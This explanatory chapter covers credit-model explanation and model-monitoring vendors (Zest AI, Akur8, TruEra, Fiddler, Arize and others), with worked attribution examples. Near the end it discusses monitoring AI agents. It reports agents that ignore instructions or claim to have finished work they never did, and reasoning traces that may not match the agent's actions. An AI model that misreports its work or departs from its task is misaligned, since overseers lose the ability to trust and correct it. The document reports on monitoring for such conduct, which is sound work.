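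The applicant also can't tell from the score how to get approved. Subtracting the utilisation score of 9.17 from 29 leaves 19.83%, which is still above the 15% cut-off. But if the applicant pays down the card and nothing else changes, the risk in the first table is 14%, and the lender approves the loan. The real drop is 15 points because high utilisation adds much more risk when there is also a missed payment. The Shapley value averages this case with others in which the missed payment is absent. The missed payment has the higher score, and removing it would lower the risk to 12%, but the applicant can't remove it unless the record is wrong. That makes the second item in the letter, high utilisation, the most useful one to the applicant.

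A letter explaining a declined loan can leave out the most useful reason. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high utilisation add 4 to the log-odds, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 on their own. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet removing either factor in the pair would lower the log-odds by the full 4. If the utilisation figure is a reporting error, nothing in the letter would prompt the applicant to check it, even though one purpose of the letter is to help people find mistakes and improve their applications.

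Ranking variables by how much changing each one alone would improve the result does not solve the problem. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a penalty that applies if either of two things is wrong. Fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so both would score zero. A lender that wants to give advice can use a counterfactual explanation instead. Nair and colleagues considered using the nearest profile that the model would approve as the baseline, but noted that the line between approval and denial is itself an estimate, and that comparing each applicant with a different profile may make it hard for the lender to explain its decisions consistently to many customers.

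## Zest AI and Akur8: companies that sell the model with its explanation

A lender that explains its own boosted-tree model has to choose a baseline, group the variables and write the table of reason codes. Zest AI, in Burbank, California, sells lenders a credit model together with the reasons for each denial and the documents that a bank's validators ask for. Akur8, in Paris, sells insurers software for building pricing models that an actuary can read without a separate explanation.

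### From high-interest loans to lending software

Douglas Merrill, a former chief information officer at Google, founded Zest as ZestCash in 2009. It began by making short-term loans directly to consumers (Kahn, 2020, *Can an A.I. algorithm help end unfair lending?*) and later took the name ZestFinance. Merrill thought machine learning could find reliable borrowers whom conventional credit scores missed. The company also supplied its scoring technology to other subprime lenders, including BlueChip Financial, which was founded by the Turtle Mountain Band of Chippewa Indians and lent online as Spotloan. In 2015 the investment firm Fortress lent ZestFinance $150 million (Rao, 2015, *Investment giant Fortress just made a big bet on online lending*).

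Spotloan was one of seven loan products that the National Consumer Law Center reviewed in *Big Data, a Big Disappointment for Scoring Consumer Creditworthiness*. BigDATAwire (2014) reported that interest rates in the review started at 134% a year. Borrowers began suing over Spotloan in 2018. Under the *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2020), ZestFinance agreed to pay $18 million and BlueChip $500,000 to settle the claims of about 366,000 borrowers. BlueChip also agreed to cancel the borrowers' remaining balances. The defendants denied wrongdoing.

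By then the company had changed its business. According to MIT Technology Review, it sold lenders a software platform called ZAML, which it had tuned while working with the Chinese search company Baidu, and did not lend money itself. Merrill left in late 2019, the company became Zest AI, and its chief operating officer, Mike de Vere, took over. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that it laid off 15% of its staff in March 2020.

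Zest now charges lenders a subscription. Its early customers included the Florida credit union VyStar and the Turkish bank Akbank, and it had also worked for Discover and BNP Paribas. By October 2020 it had raised more than $230 million, including the $150 million Fortress debt. The New York venture firm Insight Partners first invested that year. Zest AI (2024) announced that Insight invested another $200 million in December 2024, its third and largest investment in the company. Four credit unions and Citi, all customers, led a further round in November 2025. Zest AI (2025) did not give the amount, but said nearly 300 lenders used its technology, from credit unions and community banks to large institutions.

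In August 2026 Zest AI (2026) reported more than 1,500 active models, up from about 500 at the time of the Insight investment. It named Zions Bank as a new customer and said that bookings, the value of contracts signed, had grown 77% in the first half of the year, but it gave no revenue figure.

### Explaining a model that jumps

Zest's main contribution to explanation methods was generalized integrated gradients, which extends integrated gradients to models that contain trees. Merrill, Ward and colleagues published the method in *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019) while they were at ZestFinance.

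Ordinary integrated gradients only adds up slopes, so it misses the jumps in a tree's output. Suppose that a lender adds the output of a neural network to the output of a tree. Let $u$ stand for card utilisation and $d$ for the amount overdue, each rescaled so that 0 is the baseline's value and 1 is the applicant's. The predicted risk, in percentage points, is

$f = 5 + 4u + 6d + 2ud + 10\,[u > 0.5]$

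The last term is the tree, which adds 10 points once utilisation passes the halfway mark. The baseline's risk is 5% and the applicant's is 27%, so there are 22 points to explain. The slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the applicant attribute 5 points to utilisation and 7 to the overdue amount, but they miss the 10 points from the tree's jump.

Generalized integrated gradients first searches the trees for every threshold that the line crosses. Between crossings, it adds up slopes in the usual way. At each crossing, it runs the model just before and just after, and assigns the whole jump in output to the variable whose threshold the line crossed. In the example, utilisation gets 5 + 10 = 15 points and the overdue amount still gets 7, which accounts for all 22.

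If the line crosses thresholds for two variables at the same point, the method divides the jump between them using Shapley values, calculated from the model's outputs in the regions that meet there. Merrill and colleagues found that this happened at no more than a few crossings in a thousand. The method is therefore practical for underwriting models, which they say usually have hundreds or thousands of variables, far too many for exact Shapley values.

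A simple sum like the one above doesn't strictly need the new method, because a lender could explain the network with integrated gradients and the tree with Tree SHAP, then add the scores. This approach runs into problems when another nonlinear function combines the two models, or when the lender converts the result into a rank. Lenders often convert it because they want to approve a fixed share of applicants. The same change in the raw score moves someone past many applicants where scores are crowded but past few where they are sparse, so an explanation of the raw score can put the reasons in the wrong order for the rank. Merrill and colleagues objected that the SHAP methods could explain a converted score only by assuming that the input variables were independent, which they almost never are. Their own method runs the complete system, including the conversion, on either side of each jump.

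They proved that theirs is the only method satisfying a particular list of axioms, and concluded that its results were "objective, not subjective". The results are objective only once someone has chosen the two applicants to compare, and that choice can matter more here than for Shapley values. Suppose a tree adds 2 points for high utilisation alone, 4 for a large overdue amount alone, and 10 for both. If the line reaches the utilisation threshold first, utilisation gets 2 points and the overdue amount gets 8. If it reaches the overdue threshold first, the overdue amount gets 4 and utilisation gets 6. A slightly different baseline can reverse the order of the crossings, and with it the main reason on the notice, whereas Shapley values would give utilisation 4 and the overdue amount 6 in both cases.

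The paper's experiments were modest. The first used 20,000 points from an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons, with an extra variable that was pure noise, an equal mix of noise and the right answer, or the right answer itself. The method correctly gave the extra variable no credit when it was noise, part of the credit when it was mixed, and all of it when it was the answer. In the second experiment, a boosted-tree model predicted which of two overlapping ovals a point came from. The method's scores fell into three groups that matched the two ovals and the overlap, more clearly than Tree SHAP's scores did. But this compares the explanation with the shape of the data, so it doesn't test fidelity, which depends on what the model computes.

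The third experiment used public data on forest cover to train a tree model, a neural network and several combinations of the two. Converting the network's scores to ranks moved one variable, vertical distance to water, from ninth place to fifth. The experiment showed that the conversion changes explanations and that the method can run on mixed models, but not that the method's attributions were correct, because nobody knew the correct ones for the forest models. None of the three experiments used lending data.

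Zest's later account for customers, *So, you've made a credit decision… Can you explain it?* (2024), is less specific. It likens the right explanation tool to an electron microscope but doesn't name a method or report an error rate. It does describe a product for validators, an automatically generated report on how a model was built, where its data came from and how the builders checked it. De Vere told Kahn that regulators had examined Zest's systems, including a model for a large private bank that the OCC audited, and had accepted the reasons given for denials.

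### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Zest also sells a tool that searches for models that predict about as well as the lender's first choice but approve more people from groups protected by discrimination law. In the older method, called "drop one", the lender removes one input variable, checks how accuracy and the gap between groups change, then puts the variable back and tries the next. Sean Kamkar, then Zest's head of data science, compared this to taking a hammer to the model. De Vere complained that some banks used the method's poor results as an excuse to change nothing.

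Zest's alternative trains two models against each other, a technique called adversarial debiasing. The first predicts default and never receives the applicant's race. A companion model sees the first one's scores and tries to guess race from them, as Zest AI's *Automating the Search for the Fairest Model* explains. When the guesses are good, the scores must be carrying information about race, and the companion sends back small adjustments to the way the first model weighs all its variables. The usual form of such training is

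$\min_{\theta}\; \big[L_{\text{risk}}(\theta) - \lambda\,L_{\text{race}}(\theta)\big]$

Here $\theta$ stands for the credit model's internal weights, $L_{\text{risk}}$ is its error in predicting default, and $L_{\text{race}}$ is the companion's error in guessing race. Subtracting the second error rewards the credit model when the companion guesses badly. The companion keeps retraining to guess better, so the credit model can't succeed merely because the companion is weak. $\lambda$ sets how much weight the second error gets. Setting it to zero gives an ordinary credit model, and raising it produces a range of models with different trade-offs between the two errors.

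The lender can then compare the models' adverse impact ratios, meaning a protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If a model approves 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.75. A second model with a ratio of 0.85 and nearly the same accuracy would be the less discriminatory alternative. Kahn reports de Vere's example of a car lender that gave up $2 of its average $1,600 profit per loan, which let it offer 4% more loans to Black customers.

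Zest says the search uses no protected-class data in training. That is true of the credit model's inputs, but the companion model requires actual or estimated race data, and its corrections shape the credit model's weights. ZestFinance's patent, *Systems and methods for model fairness* (Kamkar, Van Veen and colleagues, 2021), doesn't settle whether a court would regard the technique as taking race into account.

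Zest AI's *FairBoost, a Tool for Fairer, Clearer Credit Underwriting for Lenders* promoted this search by citing a March 2023 statement from the CFPB's fair-lending office that lenders must look for less discriminatory alternatives. That selling point became much weaker when the CFPB dropped disparate-impact liability in 2026. When Zest announced its results in August 2026, it attributed its growth to underwriting, fraud detection and generative AI, and did not mention fair-lending tests.

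### What Zest reports and what others have measured

| Claim | When | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% more approvals at the same risk, or 50% fewer bad debts | 2020 | Zest |
| 22% more credit card approvals at VyStar at the same risk | 2020 | VyStar |
| 34% more accurate at predicting defaults in the Great Recession, had lenders used it | 2024 | Zest |
| 25% more approvals at the same risk, or 20% fewer defaults | 2025 | Zest |

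All of these figures come from the company or a customer. VyStar also invested in the company as part of an $18 million round that the Los Angeles Business Journal reported. The promised reduction in losses has fallen from 50% to 20%, although the two figures may be based on different customers and definitions.

The claim "at the same risk" is also hard to check at the time of sale. Zest produced the VyStar estimate by training on several years of the credit union's lending records. Such records show whether approved borrowers repaid, but not whether the rejected applicants whom a 22% increase would add would have repaid. The claim can't be firmly checked until the new loans have had time to default. The recession figure that Zest AI (2024) gave in testimony to Congress comes from a reconstruction of a period when no lender used the model.

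Outside researchers have tested the fairness search more than the approval figures. In a study that Zest joined, the nonprofit research organisation FinRegLab found that dropping variables did not produce less discriminatory models and often made predictions worse, while automated searches did better (*Summary of Disparate Impact Usability Results*). This supports Zest's criticism of drop one but does not confirm the company's figures for approvals or losses.

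### A premium built from tables

Akur8 has sold pricing software to insurers since 2019. It applies machine learning to the construction of generalised linear and additive models, which insurers already used. In a generalised linear model, each variable contributes a fixed amount per unit or per category to a sum, and a simple function turns the sum into a prediction. A generalised additive model lets the contribution follow a curve, so that the effect of age can fall steeply from 18 to 25, flatten out and rise again after 70. Insurers usually model the logarithm of the expected claims cost $\mu$:

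$\log \mu = b_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$

Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product:

$\mu = e^{b_0} \times e^{f_1(x_1)} \times e^{f_2(x_2)} \times \dots \times e^{f_n(x_n)}$

The first term is a base premium, and each of the others is a multiplier that an actuary can print in a table. Here is an invented tariff for car insurance with a base of €300 (ignoring expenses and profit):

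| Driver's age | Multiplier | Engine | Multiplier | Area | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 1.80 | Small | 0.90 | Rural | 0.85 |
| 25–64 | 1.00 | Medium | 1.00 | Suburban | 1.00 |
| 65 and over | 1.15 | Large | 1.25 | City | 1.20 |

A 22-year-old in a city whose car has a small engine pays 300 × 1.80 × 0.90 × 1.20 = €583.20. According to the tables, age raises the price by 80%, the small engine lowers it by 10%, and the city raises it by 20%. The multiplier for this age is 1.80 whatever the other entries are, so nobody has to run the model on altered copies of the driver's data to find the effect of age.

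Each variable's effect in euros depends on the order in which the multipliers are applied. Living in the city adds €60 if its multiplier is applied first and €97.20 if it is applied last. An insurer that wanted to divide the extra €283.20 among the three variables would face this problem, which Shapley values address. But the percentages are exact, and most customers would probably find them sufficient.

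The tables also let the actuary change the model. If the 1.80 multiplier is based on very few young drivers, the actuary can lower it to 1.65 and see exactly which prices change. Interactions between factors need their own table. An insurer that thinks young drivers with large engines are riskier than the two separate multipliers imply can add a multiplier of, say, 1.30 for that combination.

Doing all this by hand is slow, since actuaries have to choose the variables, decide where to divide the age bands and smooth out random variation in the data. Akur8's main selling point is that it automates this work. One customer quoted in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says modelling is five times faster. Another wanted to see and edit the models and "didn't want a black box that we couldn't understand".

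American regulation encourages this kind of pricing. Insurers file their rates and rating rules with state regulators, and a set of tables is much easier to file than a model made of 400 decision trees. In 2025 Akur8 launched a module that arranges a tariff in the form US regulators expect. Readable pricing also has a commercial disadvantage, because rivals can read it in public filings. Early in 2026 Akur8 bought Matrisk, whose software searches the public filings of competing insurers.

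Akur8 raised $120 million in September 2024 in a round led by the growth fund One Peak, bringing its total funding to $180 million. Akur8 (2024) listed AXA, Generali and Munich Re among more than 250 customers. By its 2025 report, it had more than 330 customers in over 40 countries, and its annual recurring revenue had grown by more than 50% in the year. In March 2026, Akur8 (2026) announced the purchase of Slope Software, which makes modelling software for life insurers, expanding its business beyond property and casualty insurance.

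### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin wants lenders, courts and hospitals to use readable models too. In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that an explanation added afterwards cannot match an opaque model in every case. If it did, the lender could use it in place of the original. So the explanation must sometimes be wrong, and the person relying on it cannot know when.

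This argument is strong against LIME, whose explanation is itself a substitute model, but weaker against exact Shapley values, which summarise the real model's outputs. The weakness of Shapley values is that they leave out information, such as how much a declined applicant would gain by paying down a credit card.

Rudin doubts that opaque models predict better. She argues that when data are noisy, many different models fit them about equally well, and at least one of these is likely to be simple. Her best example is a 2018 competition in which the credit-score company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model of home-equity borrowers and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead, and it was about as accurate as the opaque ones they tried.

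One reply is that this was a small problem, with about 10,000 applicants and two dozen variables that experts had already prepared. Zest told Congress that its models are more accurate and more stable because they use hundreds of variables, while older models use dozens. Even a small gain could easily be worth more than the explanation software costs, since cutting annual losses on a $1 billion loan book from 4% to 3.8% saves $2 million a year.

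But Zest's published comparisons are with conventional credit scores and lenders' previous methods. Some of the improvement must come from extra data and from training on the lender's own customers, and an additive model could use both. A fair test of Rudin's claim would train a readable model and an opaque one on the same hundreds of variables and compare their losses. She has proposed a similar requirement, that firms deploying an opaque model report how accurate the readable alternatives were. Without such figures, a lender can't tell how much of Zest's advantage depends on using an opaque model.

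The harder problem for Rudin is model size. An actuary can study 15 tables in an afternoon, but 300 would be much harder, and 300 variables also form 44,850 pairs that might interact. Correlated variables can also make individual tables misleading. For example, a model might add 8 points for a low card balance and subtract 6 for low utilisation. The subtraction looks absurd on its own, but the two nearly always occur together, so the net effect is 2 points in the applicant's favour. Rudin therefore insists on fewer variables. This often reduces accuracy only slightly, but it gives up the wide range of data that Zest offers as its main advantage.

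Even with a very large additive model, a lender can explain a denial to an applicant by looking up every contribution exactly and sorting them, without sampling or deciding how to fill in missing values. The lender still has to choose a baseline, as it would with a scorecard.

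## TruEra and Fiddler: from attribution research to acquisition

Many lenders wanted to keep the models their own staff had built. TruEra and Fiddler sold them software that connected to those models and explained their results. Both companies employed researchers who had helped develop feature attribution, and both later moved into testing and monitoring language models. The data company Snowflake agreed to buy TruEra's platform in May 2024, and the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler in November 2026.

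### Measuring influence with random draws

TruEra grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University by Anupam Datta and Shayak Sen. Their 2016 paper with Zick, *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, proposed a way to measure how much each input variable affects an automated decision. An analyst replaces the variable's value with one drawn at random from the population, runs the model again and measures the change. The analyst needs a dataset and permission to run the model, but doesn't need to see inside it. The same software can therefore work on boosted trees, a neural network or a model that a supplier keeps secret.

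Their main example is a hiring system for a removals company, much like the one Merrick and Taly used three years later. The system approves 20% of female applicants, and the analyst wants to know whether it is using their sex or their ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. Replacing every woman's recorded sex with a random value doesn't change the number of women approved, but doing the same with their lifting ability increases that number by 20%. The analyst concludes that the system relies on lifting ability, which an employer might be able to defend in court as a business necessity.

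For one person, the influence of variable $i$ is the probability that the random draw changes the decision:

$\iota(i) = \Pr\big[c(x_{-i}, U_i) \neq c(x)\big]$

Here $c(x)$ is the decision the person received, $U_i$ is the random draw, and $x_{-i}$ is the rest of the person's data, unchanged.

The invented loan applicant has high card utilisation (U), a missed payment (M) and a thin credit file (H). The lender declines anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%, which in that model happens only when an applicant has both U and M. Suppose 60% of all applicants have low card utilisation, 80% have no missed payment, and the two are unrelated.

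| Variables replaced with random draws | Probability that the decision changes |
|---|---|
| U | 0.60 |
| M | 0.80 |
| H | 0 |
| U and M | 0.92 |

The last figure is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.2$, because the lender still declines the applicant only if both draws are bad. Card utilisation adds 0.60 if the analyst replaces it first, but only 0.12 if the analyst replaces it after the missed payment. Datta and Sen's group averaged each feature's additions over all orders of replacement. The resulting Shapley values are 0.36 for card utilisation, 0.56 for the missed payment and zero for the thin file. They add up to 0.92, the probability that the lender would approve a randomly chosen applicant.

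The thin file scored 3.67 when the software divided up the predicted risk, because it does raise the risk. It scores zero here because it made no difference to the decision. The missed payment scores higher than card utilisation only because it is less common among applicants. If the analyst swaps in the values of a single applicant with no problems, instead of drawing at random, the two variables score 0.5 each. With random draws, therefore, a change in who applies for loans can alter the scores even if the model stays the same.

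Datta and colleagues recommended random draws as the baseline for general questions about a system, and one fixed person's values for asking why the system treated person A differently from person B. Merrick and Taly later made this choice of baseline their main subject.

Averaging over sets of variables matters when changing any one variable alone would leave the decision the same, because each variable would then seem to have no influence. The researchers tested this on real data by training a model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people whose results they examined, no single variable influenced the model's decision. This is more likely with a yes-or-no output than with a risk score, since most changes move a score at least slightly.

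When the analyst replaces several variables together, they draw the new values jointly, as if copying them from one random person. These values fit together, but they may be inconsistent with the applicant's remaining data.

The group justified the Shapley average using monotonicity instead of the linearity axiom, which they thought made little sense for this purpose. Under monotonicity, if sex consistently had a larger effect on the second of someone's two loan applications, it should get a higher score in the second explanation. Lundberg and Lee published a very similar condition, called consistency, a year later.

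The method can also explain a gap between groups. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, though it never receives anyone's sex. The lender randomly draws a new value for how long each applicant has worked for their current employer, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 6. That variable's influence on the gap is therefore 9 points, and it puts women at a disadvantage. Reports about groups might reveal something about the individuals in the data, but Datta and colleagues proved that, for several useful kinds of report, a small amount of random noise is enough to protect them.

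In 2016 the researchers had no software for others to use and were looking for industrial partners so they could try the method on working systems, according to The Kurzweil Library's *How to make opaque AI decisionmaking accountable*. Datta and Sen founded TruEra in 2019 with Will Uppington, who became chief executive.

### Scoring neurons inside an image network

Before that, Datta and Sen had also worked on explaining what happens between a network's input and its output. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) scored the neurons inside VGG16, a widely used image classifier, instead of the pixels fed into it. The network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. DARPA helped fund the work.

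The method splits the network at one layer. The part before it, $h$, turns an image $x$ into a list of neuron activities $z = h(x)$, and the part after it, $g$, turns those activities into an output. The influence of neuron $j$ is the slope of the output with respect to that neuron's activity, averaged over a chosen set of images $P$:

$\chi_j = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z = h(x)}\right]$

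The researcher chooses the layer, the images and the output to explain. The output can be a comparison, such as the network's score for "sports car" minus its score for "convertible". If a small increase in the activity of a neuron that responds to wheels raises both scores by the same amount, that neuron has zero influence on the comparison, however much it helps the network to recognise cars. A neuron that responds to a hard roof might raise the first score and lower the second, which would give it a high influence.

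The real network behaved much like this. Leino and colleagues looked for the units in a middle layer that most influenced the network to label a photograph "sports car", and the top two responded to a wheel and to the side of the car. For the choice of "sports car" over "convertible", the top unit responded to the hard top. To see what a unit responded to, they measured how strongly each pixel affected it and brightened the influential pixels in the photograph. The label "hard top" is therefore a person's interpretation of the brightened pixels, although it fit most of the cars they showed.

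They tested the scores by switching off neurons in a later layer, starting with the most influential, and recording how fast the network's score for its chosen label fell. It fell faster than when they removed pixels in the order given by integrated gradients. The comparison slightly favors the neurons, because a neuron in a late layer already combines information from the whole image.

Ranking the neurons once for a whole class of images gave a better result. It worked almost as well as ranking them separately for each image, whereas ranking pixels once per class worked badly. A pelican can be anywhere in a photograph, so the pixels that matter in one picture are of little use in the next, but the network may use the same neurons for every pelican.

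The group then kept only the neurons with the strongest influence on a class, positive or negative, and set the rest of the layer's 4,096 neurons to zero. The result was a smaller network that they called an expert. This table gives recall, the share of a class's images that each network recognised:

| Class | Full network | Expert chosen by influence | Expert chosen by activity |
|---|---|---|---|
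| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

None of these networks wrongly put an image from another class into the class being tested. The best experts used less than a quarter of the layer's neurons, and as few as 1% of them, about 41, could match the full network. The researchers tried many sizes and reported the one with the highest recall, which probably overstates the experts' performance somewhat. They also tested only five of ImageNet's thousand classes, a small sample.

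The last column matters most for later research. A neuron can be very active without affecting the output. Experts built from the most active neurons needed at least half of the layer to match the full network, and recognised nothing with around 1% of it. Anyone who explains a network by its most active neurons has to account for this result.

This work anticipated part of mechanistic interpretability. The group looked for recognisable internal features, measured their effect on the output and checked the result by switching neurons off. But they scored the neurons of one layer at a time and did not work out how the activations of earlier neurons combined to produce those of later ones. The method was also commercially limited because it did not work on the boosted trees that lenders favoured, which have no neurons.

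Leino and colleagues disagreed with the inventors of integrated gradients about whether scores should add up to the change in the output. Leino's group measured influence as an average slope, so their scores didn't have to. Critics thought this led to strange results. The group replied that a measure of sensitivity doesn't need to divide anything up, and that even some respected measures of voting power don't add up to a fixed total. They suspected that the two kinds of score suited different uses. The sum is useful when explaining a declined loan, because it shows that the explanation covers the whole change in the output, but it isn't needed for deciding which neurons to switch off.

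### TruEra's banks and its move to language models

TruEra raised about $43 million. When it announced its sale to Snowflake, it named eight customers, including the banks Standard Chartered, Union Bank and KBC and the insurer Zurich. The list also included companies that didn't have to send letters to declined applicants, such as the publisher HarperCollins and the data-centre company Equinix.

In the same announcement the founders divided the product into monitoring, root cause analysis and explainability. Root cause analysis means finding out why a model's results have changed, and attribution is well suited to it. If the baseline stays the same, the change in a model's average output between two months equals the sum of the changes in the variables' average scores:

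$\bar{f}_{\text{June}} - \bar{f}_{\text{March}} = \sum_i \big(\bar{\phi}_{i,\text{June}} - \bar{\phi}_{i,\text{March}}\big)$

Suppose a bank's average predicted default risk rises from 8% in March to 11% in June. The average attribution score has risen by 2.5 percentage points for income, 0.3 for card utilisation and 0.2 for everything else. The team therefore checks the income data first and finds that a supplier has started sending monthly figures instead of annual ones. Approximate scores are good enough here because they only have to show the team where to look, and no applicant sees them.

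Language models changed what TruEra's customers needed to check. A credit model turns a few dozen or a few hundred variables into one number, while a chatbot turns thousands of words of instructions, documents and conversation into a paragraph. Software can still calculate how much each word affected the probability of the next one, but words have no natural baseline, the number of combinations is vast, and a score for every pair of input and output words would be almost unreadable. Customers also needed to know, more urgently, whether the answer was right.

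TruEra's response was TruLens, a free, open-source library. Its first version explained neural networks with methods that included influence-directed explanations. The company then turned it into a tool for evaluating applications built on language models. Many of these use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): the software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. TruLens scores such applications with three checks that TruEra called the RAG Triad:

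- Context relevance: do the retrieved documents bear on the question?
- Groundedness: do the documents support what the answer states?
- Answer relevance: does the answer address the question?

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot what an unarranged overdraft costs, and it wrongly answers £5. If the software retrieved a page about mortgages, the first check fails and the bank should fix its search. If it retrieved the right page, which gives the fee as £15, the groundedness check fails and the problem is in how the model wrote its answer. The checks can find the faulty step, but they don't show why the model wrote "£5".

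Another language model usually scores the answers, and TruEra used smaller models to keep down the cost of checking large numbers of them. The score is an estimate of quality and can be wrong. Unlike a Shapley value, it has no exact definition in terms of what the model that wrote the answer computes, so the kind of fidelity that matters for a lender's letter doesn't apply.

### What Snowflake bought

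Snowflake stores and analyses data for businesses, and nearly 10,000 companies used its platform at the time. In its announcement, Snowflake described TruEra's platform as a way to evaluate and monitor language-model applications and other machine-learning models in use. Snowflake wanted to help customers catch hallucinations (confident false statements), bias and toxic output, and find the cause when a model's performance declined. The announcement did not include the purchase price.

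In announcing the purchase, Snowflake mentioned explainability only as one of the skills of the staff who would join, including all three founders. TruEra had listed "fast, accurate explainability" as a part of its product equal to monitoring. Some attribution probably came with the purchase anyway, since Snowflake praised the root cause analysis for machine-learning models, which is the sort of job TruEra's researchers had built their methods to do. But Snowflake did not present the purchase as a way to explain decisions to a bank's customers or examiners.

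TruLens, which TruEra developed last, is the part of the company that most clearly survived the sale. It remained open source, and Snowflake built its own evaluation service for language-model applications around it.

### Fiddler's changing product

Krishna Gade founded Fiddler in 2018. He had worked at Facebook on explaining why particular posts appeared in a person's news feed, which a model ranked by weighing many signals about each post. Fiddler applied the same idea to other companies' models, using feature attribution to explain individual predictions. It marketed itself as an explainable-AI company, and its early customers included financial firms.

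Fiddler's research staff included Ankur Taly, one of the three inventors of integrated gradients, the method Leino and colleagues had used for comparison. FinRegLab and Stanford researchers later tested tools from Fiddler and other vendors on credit models.

Fiddler raised $32 million in 2021. In the early 2020s it began to describe its business as model performance management, which meant monitoring customers' models after launch, alerting them to changes and helping them find the cause. Attribution was still used, as it was in TruEra's root cause analysis, but it had become a diagnostic step inside a monitoring product. The shift made commercial sense because a validator may need an explanation of a model once a year, while the team that runs the model needs monitoring every day. Every company with models in use has such a team, whether or not a regulator supervises the company.

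By the time Fiddler raised another $30 million in January 2026, it was focused on controlling AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as databases, email and payment systems. According to Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, developers use Fiddler's platform before launching an agent to look for problems such as malicious code and leaks of training data, and to find the combination of models and settings with the lowest risk. After launch, Centor, a set of Fiddler's own models, filters malicious prompts and blocks harmful output. Fiddler says Centor adds less than 80 milliseconds to each request it reviews.

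An attribution tool produces a report after the model has run, and someone decides what to do about it. Centor blocks or allows each request without waiting for a person, so a mistake can stop legitimate work or let an attack through. Customers most need to know how often it makes each kind of mistake, which its speed does not measure.

### CrowdStrike's agreement

CrowdStrike announced at its European conference in early November 2026 that it had agreed to buy Fiddler and Dreadnode, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. It did not disclose the price, but the Wall Street Journal reported $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing*). CrowdStrike would pay mostly in cash, with some shares handed over in stages. It expected both purchases to close in the last quarter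 of its 2027 financial year, which ends in January 2027. As of early December 2026, there was no report that either had closed.

Fiddler's software will become a product called Falcon Observe. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, called it "the flight recorder for every agent". CrowdStrike (2026) promised that the product would let companies see what every agent did, understand why it acted and prove that it had stayed within its task. According to Otto, ordinary security tools miss an agent that has a valid password and permission to use its tools but ignores its instructions or claims to have finished work it never did. Fiddler's software traces an agent's steps, flags changes in behaviour and invented answers, and keeps records for auditors.

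This is observability, the vendors' word for recording and analysing what a system does while in use. Suppose a bank's agent should refund a £40 fee but refunds £400. The trace might show that it found the right account, wrote in its reasoning that the bank owed the customer £40, then told the payment system to refund £400. An engineer can see where the task went wrong and add a check before that step. This record is probably more useful to the bank than a score for every word in the agent's instructions.

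The trace is weaker as an account of why the agent acted. The model produced the reasoning in it as text, and in this example the text gives the correct amount while the action does not. Even when the text and the action agree, the written reasons may not match the computation behind the action. A lender's attribution scores have a related weakness because they depend on the baseline, but the software obtains them by running the model on altered inputs. To get comparable evidence about an agent, an engineer would have to change its instructions or internal activity and run the task again.

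Gade still uses the language of explanation. Deutscher quoted him in SiliconANGLE as saying that companies need to understand their agents' actions, intervene when they go wrong "and explain why". Kurtz also appealed to accountability, saying that "the model did it" would not satisfy a regulator or a board. Banks heard much the same argument about credit models in the late 2010s. But neither Otto nor Deutscher mentions feature attribution, credit models or adverse action notices when describing what Fiddler sells, so the reported $400 million is poor evidence of what attribution was worth. CrowdStrike may well get Fiddler's older explanation software with the purchase, but its stated reason for buying was to monitor agents.

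## Arize, Arthur, WhyLabs and Aporia: companies that monitor models in use

Fiddler and TruEra moved from explaining models to monitoring them. Arize, Arthur, WhyLabs and Aporia, all founded within a few years of 2019, built their businesses on monitoring. Their software records what a customer's model does from day to day and warns the team that runs it when something changes. Arthur added explanations later, as TechCrunch reported when the company raised $42 million in 2022. By October 2026 the other three had been sold or had closed.

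### Logs and outcomes

An attribution explains one decision, but monitoring a model requires comparing thousands of decisions over time, so the software first logs each one. For a loan application, it records the date, model version, input variables, score and decision, with a reference number so that the lender can later add whether the borrower repaid.

Some vendors collected less data than this. WhyLabs advertised that it took its measurements on the customer's own systems and never moved or copied the raw data. It said security teams at banks and healthcare companies had approved this arrangement. A count of applicants in each score band is enough to detect drift, but recalculating one applicant's attribution scores requires the full application.

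The most direct test of a credit model is whether its predictions come true, but this takes time. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5% over 12 months. If the model is right, about five will default, and the lender can count them after a year. But even if every customer's risk really is 5%, there is about a 13% chance that eight or more will default, so the lender needs many more than 100 customers to distinguish a bad model from chance.

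In the meantime, the lender can check whether current applicants resemble the people whose data it used to build the model. If they don't, the lender has some reason to doubt the predictions before any loan goes bad.

### The population stability index

Banks had a measure of this long before the start-ups arrived. The population stability index (PSI) sorts applicants into $B$ bands, often by score, and compares each band's share of applicants now, $p_j$, with its share when the lender built the model, $q_j$:

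$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{B} (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$

Here is an invented lender with three bands:

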